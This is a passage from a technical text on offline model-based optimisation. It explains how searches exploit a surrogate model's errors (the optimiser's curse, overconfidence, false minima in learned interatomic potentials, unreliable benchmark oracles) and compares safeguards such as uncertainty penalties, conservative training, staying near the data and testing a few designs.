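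Jiang and colleagues recommend comparing searches with and without calibration in simulations that take little compute before deciding whether to calibrate. The simulation should resemble the real problem in its noise, number of inputs and budget, and it needs far more than five runs. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is 22 percentage points with five runs and 5 percentage points with 100.

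## How optimisers exploit a surrogate's errors, and how to limit it

In the previous section's searches, a wrong prediction usually wasted only one experiment, because the laboratory measured the chosen candidate and corrected the error by refitting the surrogate with the result. In offline model-based optimisation, the dataset is fixed and the search runs on the surrogate alone, so nobody tests a design until the search has finished. Engineers and chemists work this way when each test is very slow or expensive. The search may go through millions of designs before it returns the one with the best prediction, and that design will probably perform worse than predicted.

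### Why the winner disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this problem for companies that estimate the value of several projects and choose the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the chosen project is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased (neither too high nor too low on average).

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let f be a candidate's true value and μ its prediction. Call the candidate with the highest prediction the winner, and the one with the highest true value the best. The winner's prediction is at least as high as the best candidate's, and its true value is at most as high. Therefore

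μ(winner) − f(winner) ≥ μ(best) − f(best)

The right-hand side averages zero because the predictions are unbiased and their errors don't affect which candidate is truly best. So the left-hand side, the disappointment, averages at least zero.

If all the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and Gaussian, the selection depends only on the errors. Smith and Winkler calculated the average disappointment for up to ten candidates, and the same calculation extends to larger searches.

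| Equally good candidates | Average disappointment, in error standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The disappointment shrinks slowly as the candidates' true values move further apart and the best one is chosen more often. With three candidates whose true values are one error standard deviation apart, the best one is chosen 73% of the time and the average disappointment is still 0.54. In their correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the original paper's figure of 0.22 for this case to a mistake in the simulation.

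The disappointment is also smaller when candidates share errors. If a surrogate overrates every candidate by the same amount, the choice doesn't change and selection adds no further error. Similar compounds tend to have similar errors, so choosing from a million variations on a few hundred structures is more like choosing from a much shorter list.

### What overconfidence adds

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior. Suppose the true values of 1,000 candidates have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the surrogate's errors also have a standard deviation of 1. The predictions then have a standard deviation of √2, and the highest is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. For Gaussians, the expected true value of a candidate with prediction μ is

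μ × τ² / (τ² + e²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true values and e is that of the errors. Here the factor is one half, so the winner's expected true value is 2.3. A scientist who shrinks every prediction this way isn't disappointed on average. The shrunken value is already the average true value given the predictions, so using those predictions to choose a candidate introduces no new bias.

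Suppose the surrogate's stated error is 0.3 when it is really 1. The factor becomes 1 / 1.09 = 0.92, and the winner's expected value appears to be 4.2. The average shortfall of 1.9 is more than six times the stated standard deviation after shrinking, which is 0.29, and it grows with a longer search.

| Candidates searched | Highest prediction | Average true value | Value expected with a stated error of 0.3 |
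|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 6.3 |

The longer search still finds better candidates in this example. Overconfidence makes the chosen candidate's predicted value too high, but it doesn't change which candidate is chosen, because correcting for it would shrink every prediction by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged.

The choice itself gets worse when some candidates have larger errors than others. Suppose the laboratory has 1,000 familiar candidates and 1,000 unfamiliar ones, with error standard deviations of 0.3 and 2 respectively, and the true values in both groups vary as before.

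| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Highest prediction | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| Average true value of that candidate | 3.1 | 1.4 |

A search for the highest prediction almost always picks an unfamiliar candidate and gets less than half the value it could have had. Shrinking the predictions using each group's correct error would reverse the choice, but using the stated error of 0.3 for both groups would not.

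Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian remedy needs probability distributions that may not be available. For a surrogate, a scientist can estimate the factor by plotting held-out measurements against their predictions and fitting a line. In the example with equal errors, the slope would be about one half. But held-out measurements come mostly from familiar candidates, so the fitted slope may be nearly 1 for those and not apply to the candidates the search picks.

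### Following the slope away from the data

Choosing from a fixed list limits the damage from a surrogate's errors, because the list may contain few candidates with very large errors. A gradient search has no such limit, since it starts from a known design and repeatedly changes the inputs in the direction that raises the prediction fastest.

Near any design, the network's slope is the sum of the true slope, with steepness a, and an error, with steepness b. In a problem with hundreds of inputs, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. A small step along the network's slope then delivers only a fraction of the predicted gain:

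true gain / predicted gain = a² / (a² + b²)

This has the same form as the shrinkage factor, with steepness in place of standard deviation. Half the gain is real if the two slopes are equally steep, and only a tenth if the error is three times as steep. As the search moves away from the data, training no longer limits b, and the true function may turn downwards while the prediction keeps rising.

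Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, show this in a one-dimensional example. They trained a network on noisy readings from half the range of a curve with two bumps. In the other half, the network's prediction kept rising where the true curve fell to zero, so the input with the highest prediction was worthless.

Generative search has the same weakness. A generative model proposes designs and the surrogate scores them. Retraining the generative model on the highest-scoring designs then moves its next proposals further from the original data. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, point out that both the surrogate's predictions and its uncertainty estimates become unreliable far from that data.

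An ensemble doesn't remove the problem. Suppose five networks have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The error of their average then has a standard deviation of 0.45, so among a million equally good designs, the one with the highest average prediction is overrated by about 2.2. If the errors are Gaussian, their average is independent of their spread, so the networks disagree no more about this design than about any other, even though they overrate it. If the search subtracts the spread from the score, it favours designs where the five errors happen to be close together. The winner is then less overrated, but its error bar is unusually narrow. Real networks do worse because they share some errors, and for the reasons given earlier, their agreement is only weak evidence that a prediction is right.

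### Airfoils and the penalty for uncertainty

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization*, give predicted and actual values for airfoils (wing cross-sections) that they redesigned to lower the average drag at six speeds. They trained the surrogate on 82% of 17,386 flow simulations covering 1,420 shapes. On the held-out simulations, its predictions of average drag were off by only about one drag count (0.0001 in the drag coefficient).

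An evolutionary search then looked for the shape with the lowest predicted drag. Each search was repeated five times, and the winning shapes were simulated. The table also includes a cautious search, explained below, and a search that used simulations throughout. All values are average drag reductions in counts, so higher is better.

| Starting airfoil | Search | Predicted | Simulated | Simulations throughout |
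|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1% thick | Plain | 22.6 | 12.7 | 33.5 |
| 8.1% thick | Cautious | 33.2 | 26.9 | 33.5 |
| 10.1% thick | Plain | 19.8 | 16.0 | 23.4 |
| 10.1% thick | Cautious | 20.9 | 22.7 | 23.4 |
| RAE2822 | Plain | 92.9 | 65.4 | 91.5 |
| RAE2822 | Cautious | 91.6 | 87.5 | 91.5 |

On the RAE2822, a standard test airfoil, the plain search found a shape with a predicted improvement of 92.9 counts, but the actual improvement was 65.4. The error of 27.5 counts is nearly thirty times the surrogate's average error on held-out shapes. The search considered fewer than 1,700 shapes, and the surrogate's input included a real simulation of each one at cruising speed. A larger search with less information could easily produce a larger error.

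The cautious search minimised the upper end of the drag's 90% interval instead of the predicted drag. For a quantity to maximise, the equivalent score is

μ − κ√v

This is the upper confidence bound with the sign of the uncertainty term reversed. When no test will follow, a large epistemic variance v is a reason to avoid a candidate rather than try it. With κ = 2, materials A and B scored 10.3 and 13.3 under the upper confidence bound, so the laboratory measured B. A manufacturer that has to choose now, without another test, scores them 9.7 and 6.7 and uses A.

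The cautious search got better simulated results from all three starting shapes. On the RAE2822, the plain search preferred shapes that the surrogate overrated, but the surrogate had given those shapes wide intervals, so the penalty kept the cautious search away from them. The intervals were less reliable for the thinnest airfoil, and both searches kept some overrated shapes there. The size of the benefit is also uncertain with five runs. On the RAE2822, the cautious search beat the plain one by 22 counts, but the reported standard errors are 23.3 for the plain search and 6.0 for the cautious one.

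### How large the penalty has to be

The example with familiar and unfamiliar candidates shows that κ is hard to choose because the value needed grows with the number of candidates. Subtracting κ times the error from each prediction has to bring the best unfamiliar candidate below the best familiar one. This takes a κ of about 1.8 with 100 candidates in each group, 2.3 with 1,000, and 3.4 with a million. A penalty that works in a small search can therefore fail in a larger one, even if the error bars are correct.

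*Uncertainty-Aware Offline Data-Driven Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses held-out data to choose the penalty. It raises the penalty until a chosen share of held-out outcomes, such as 90%, is no worse than the penalised prediction. If the error bars are Gaussian and correct, 90% corresponds to a κ of 1.28 regardless of how many designs the search considers. That is too small even for the 100 candidates in the example. The held-out data are also more like the training data than the final designs are.

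Lyu and colleagues' main contribution is a rule for problems with several objectives, such as making a beam both cheap and light. A search usually discards a design if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose design P has a predicted cost and weight of 5 each, and design Q has 6 each, but the cautious values for both objectives are 9 for P and 7 for Q. The usual rule discards Q. The new rule compares all four numbers for each design and keeps both, because P has better predictions and Q has better cautious values. This can prevent a wrong elimination, but it can't rank Q ahead of P, because P still has the better predictions. They report that the rule worked with Gaussian processes, quantile regression and Bayesian neural networks.

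Penalties count against every unfamiliar design, including any real breakthrough, and they can't help if the surrogate is confidently wrong. The weighted conformal intervals described earlier become infinitely wide in some of these cases, which at least gives a warning.

### Teaching the surrogate not to overrate its own optima

Another approach changes the training instead of the score. Trabucco and colleagues introduced it in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021). During training, the software runs a gradient search on the unfinished network to find designs with high predictions. It then adjusts the weights to lower those predictions relative to the ones for measured designs. The loss is, in essence,

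average squared error + α × (average prediction for found designs − average prediction for measured designs)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The squared error holds the predictions in place near the data, so the penalty mostly lowers them elsewhere. This addresses the gradient search directly, because the training includes the same kind of search that will later look for weaknesses. It also needs no uncertainty estimate.

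But the penalty can't distinguish a false peak from a true one. Both have high predictions and no measurements, so the penalty lowers both. If α is too small, false peaks remain, and if it is too large, the search stays at designs the laboratory already has. Choosing α well would take measurements of new designs, which an offline search lacks.

### Molecules that satisfy only one model

Chemists use generators to propose molecules that a surrogate predicts will be active against a disease-related protein. Renz and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, drew attention to ways in which these generators fail without the usual tests detecting it. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, describe and repeat the main experiment:

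1. Split a dataset of active and inactive molecules into two random halves.
2. Train one model on the first half, and use its score to guide the generator.
3. Train a control model on the same half with a different random seed, and another control model on the second half.
4. Track all three scores as the generator improves its molecules.

All three models were random forests that predicted the same property with about the same accuracy, so a truly active molecule should score similarly on all three. On three datasets, the guiding model's score kept rising while the control scores levelled off much lower, and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators exploited quirks of one model.

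Langevin and colleagues checked whether the gap existed before any generator ran. They held back a tenth of each dataset and scored those molecules, along with close variants of them, using the same three models. On one dataset, the molecules with the highest guiding scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the model trained on the other half. The gap for generated molecules was no larger than expected from their high scores. Langevin and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to the models, which were trained on only 667 to 842 molecules, as few as 40 of them active.

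This is still the optimiser's curse, because picking the highest scores from a list of ordinary molecules also picks favourable errors, and a generator does the same on a larger scale. The new result is useful because it provides a quick check. If two equally accurate models disagree about the top-scoring held-out molecules, neither is ready to guide a search.

Langevin and colleagues made the models more stable by using more trees and basing every prediction on at least three molecules. The gap then nearly disappeared on one of the original datasets. It was also small on a new dataset, but they had split near-identical molecules between its two halves, and models trained on such similar halves can agree and both be wrong. Renz and colleagues had suggested stopping the generator once the control scores stop rising. This is a sensible precaution, but it requires holding data back from the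 guiding model.

Agreement between the models didn't guarantee sensible chemistry either. Some of the generated molecules contained repeated rings and long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds, which are undesirable in a drug. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) reports that a generator optimising only a docking score, which estimates how well a molecule fits into a protein, also produced unreasonable, greasy molecules.

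Better error bars wouldn't fix that, because the score leaves out much of what a drug needs. The review *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design* treats incomplete scores and the exploitation of a model's biases as separate risks. The remedy for an incomplete score is to add the missing requirements, such as whether a chemist could make the molecule.

### Staying near the data

Brookes and colleagues tested several search methods on designing fluorescent proteins. They trained surrogates on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth of a real dataset, so a method had to improve on the training sequences to succeed. The surrogates were a single network, an ensemble of 5 networks and an ensemble of 20. Each method could consider 10,000 sequences.

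Three of the methods optimised the surrogate with no preference for familiar sequences. For all three, the sequences with the highest predictions clearly weren't the brightest. This happened even though two of the methods took the surrogate's uncertainty into account, one of them by maximising the probability of improvement.

Brookes and colleagues' own method, conditioning by adaptive sampling, weighs the prediction against how much a sequence resembles the data. It draws designs x from

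p(x | success) ∝ P(success | x) × p(x)

where P(success | x) comes from the surrogate and p(x) from a generative network trained on the 5,000 sequences. Suppose the surrogate gives an exotic sequence a 90% chance of success and a more ordinary one 30%. If the ordinary sequence is a thousand times more probable under p(x), the method prefers it by a factor of more than 300.

Very few ordinary sequences meet an ambitious target, so the method starts with a modest one, refits its generator to the sequences that meet it, then raises the target and repeats. At each step it multiplies a sequence's weight by p(x) divided by the sequence's probability under the current generator. Without that correction, the search could drift further from the data with every step.

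This method found the brightest proteins of all those tested. But it depends on p(x) being a good guide to where the surrogate is accurate. A very bright protein unlike anything in the dataset gets almost no weight, no matter how low the surrogate's uncertainty is.

Fannjiang and Listgarten's autofocusing retrains the surrogate during the search, which lets the search move further. Each retraining gives more weight to measurements that resemble the designs in the current search, so that the surrogate is most accurate for those designs. The reweighting adds no new information, and if the search moves far enough, only a few measurements have much influence.

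A trust region sets a hard boundary instead. The search may only consider designs within some distance of the best measured one. After each test, the laboratory compares the gain with the prediction:

ρ = actual gain / predicted gain

In a common version, the region grows if ρ is above about three quarters and shrinks if it is below about one quarter. The plain airfoil search had a ratio of 0.70 on the RAE2822 and 0.56 on the thinnest airfoil. Koratikere and Leifsson's method in the previous section similarly changes the size of its alterations after successes and failures. An offline search doesn't measure actual gains, so the scientist has to fix the size of the region in advance. Distance is also a crude measure, since changing one atom can destroy a drug's activity.

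### Simulations that fall into false minima

A simulation with a learned interatomic potential also searches for low-energy arrangements of atoms, so if the network wrongly predicts a low energy for an impossible arrangement, the simulation can fall into it. *How to validate machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2022) shows this for silicon under compression. With one candidate potential, the simulated atoms formed an unphysical structure with too many neighbours around each atom. Once a simulation is in such a false minimum, it can't easily return to realistic structures, even if the potential describes those correctly.

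The opposite error, a false energy barrier, is harder to notice. It keeps the simulation from reaching a real structure, much as a wrongly low prediction keeps a laboratory from testing a good candidate.

Cărare, Thiemann and colleagues (2025), in *Global properties of the energy landscape*, searched for false minima in learned potentials. They first used quantum-mechanical calculations to map the stable shapes of six small molecules, such as aspirin, and the transition states between them. They then ran the same search algorithms on each learned potential. Every learned potential had stable structures that don't exist, including some with hydrogen atoms bonded to several other atoms. A simpler physics-based method had none, so the search wasn't the cause. The learned potentials also missed more than half of the real transition states.

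When Cărare and colleagues added structures from the paths between the real stable shapes to the training data, the potentials became more accurate along those paths but had more false minima. This makes sense, because the added structures were all realistic and gave the network no information about impossible ones.

Adversarial sampling collects the missing examples on purpose. Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021), in *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks*, run a gradient search on the ensemble's uncertainty instead of its prediction:

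1. Start from a known structure and move the atoms in the direction that most increases the networks' disagreement.
2. Favour structures with a reasonably low predicted energy, since a real simulation would rarely visit the others.
3. Calculate the true energy and forces for the structures found, and retrain on them.

This search finds weak points without running long simulations and waiting for one to fail. It needs a source of true values, so it doesn't help when testing is impossible. It also finds only errors on which the networks disagree, so it would miss a false minimum that they all share, where predicted energy and uncertainty would both be low. Running the intended simulation or energy minimisation on the potential and checking the results for impossible structures would catch some of these minima.

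Some false minima are harmless. In *Benchmarking empirical and machine-learned interatomic potentials using phase diagram predictions for Lead* (2026), minimising the energy of hot structures often left a few atoms only 1.3 to 1.7 Å apart, which is impossibly close for lead. But a broad sampling of possible structures never found these false minima, so they must occupy very small regions of the space of structures, and they did not affect the predicted phases. Different minimisation software produced fewer of them.

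### Benchmarks that score designs with another model

Comparing the safeguards requires knowing how good the final designs are. Making and testing them is expensive, so most benchmarks for protein and DNA design train a second model on the full dataset and treat its predictions as the truth. Brookes and colleagues did this with a Gaussian process. The second model also has errors, and a design method can exploit them just as it exploits the surrogate's.

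Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident Oracles*, ranked 12 design methods on a fluorescent protein task and a DNA task by the best score in a batch of 128 designs. When they retrained the scoring model with different random seeds, three different methods came first across five seeds on the protein task.

Changing the scoring model's architecture had a larger effect. The table shows how four methods rank on the protein task under three commonly used scoring models.

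| Design method | Design Bench model | TAPE | ESM-1b |
|---|---|---|---|
| BootGen | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| GFN-AL | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Conservative objective model | 6 | 8 | 11 |

A researcher who used ESM-1b would recommend GFN-AL, which ranks tenth out of 12 under the other two models. On the DNA task, BootGen came first with every seed, but Surana and colleagues attribute this to BootGen exploiting the scoring model, which is unreliable outside the training data.

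The rankings by seed also don't establish which safeguards work. Plain gradient search ranked above the conservative model with three of five seeds on the DNA task, but below it with every seed on the protein task. Autofocusing improved on conditioning by adaptive sampling with every seed on the DNA task, but with only three of five on the protein task.

The scoring rule adds to the problem because taking the best of 128 scores favours designs whose errors happen to raise their scores. If the designs are equally good, the best score will be too high by about 2.6 standard deviations of the error. Errors are larger far from the data, so a method that proposes designs there has a better chance of getting a high score by luck. These benchmarks can therefore reward methods for moving away from the data, which the safeguards are meant to prevent.

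Surana and colleagues suggest adding checks based on biology and physics to remove implausible sequences before the model scores them. Another option is a dataset that includes every possible design. One such dataset covers all 65,536 DNA sequences of length eight, so a benchmark can look up the measured value of any sequence. However, a search through such short sequences can't get very far from the data.

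### Testing a few designs before committing

All the failures in this section come from computational studies. Yang and colleagues simulated their airfoils but did not build them, nobody synthesised the generated molecules or made the designed proteins, and the work on small molecules used quantum-mechanical calculations for the true energies. The mathematics of selection also applies in a laboratory, but these cases don't show how often real projects lose money because of a surrogate's errors.

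A laboratory needs very few tests to find out whether its own surrogate is overconfident. If the predicted distributions are correct, a design has a 5% chance of falling below the lower end of its 90% interval. The chance that two unrelated designs both do so is 0.25%, so two such failures are strong evidence of overconfidence. In the example where the winner's expected value seemed to be 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.29, a single precise measurement near 2.3 would be enough to show it.

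Tests also improve the choice of design. In the same example, the design with the highest of 1,000 predictions has an average true value of 2.3. If the laboratory precisely measures the ten designs with the highest predictions and keeps the best, the average rises to about 3.0. No reanalysis of the existing data could produce this gain, because the predictions alone can't show which of the ten rank highly because of prediction error.

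That calculation assumes independent errors, but the errors for the airfoils were not independent. Yang and colleagues simulated every shape in the final population of 32 and picked the best. For the plain search on the RAE2822, this raised the average drag reduction only from 65.4 to 69.9 counts, still far below the 87.5 that the cautious search achieved with its first choice. By then the whole population had moved to a region where the surrogate overestimated performance, so its errors were largely the same for all 32 shapes.

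It is therefore better to test designs chosen with different levels of caution. A laboratory with ten tests could take a few designs from a search with no penalty, a few from searches with increasing penalties, and one or two close to the best design it has already measured. If the designs chosen without a penalty fall short of their predictions and the more cautious ones perform as predicted, the penalty was needed, and the results show roughly how large it should be. The laboratory can then add all ten measurements to the data, refit the surrogate and search again.
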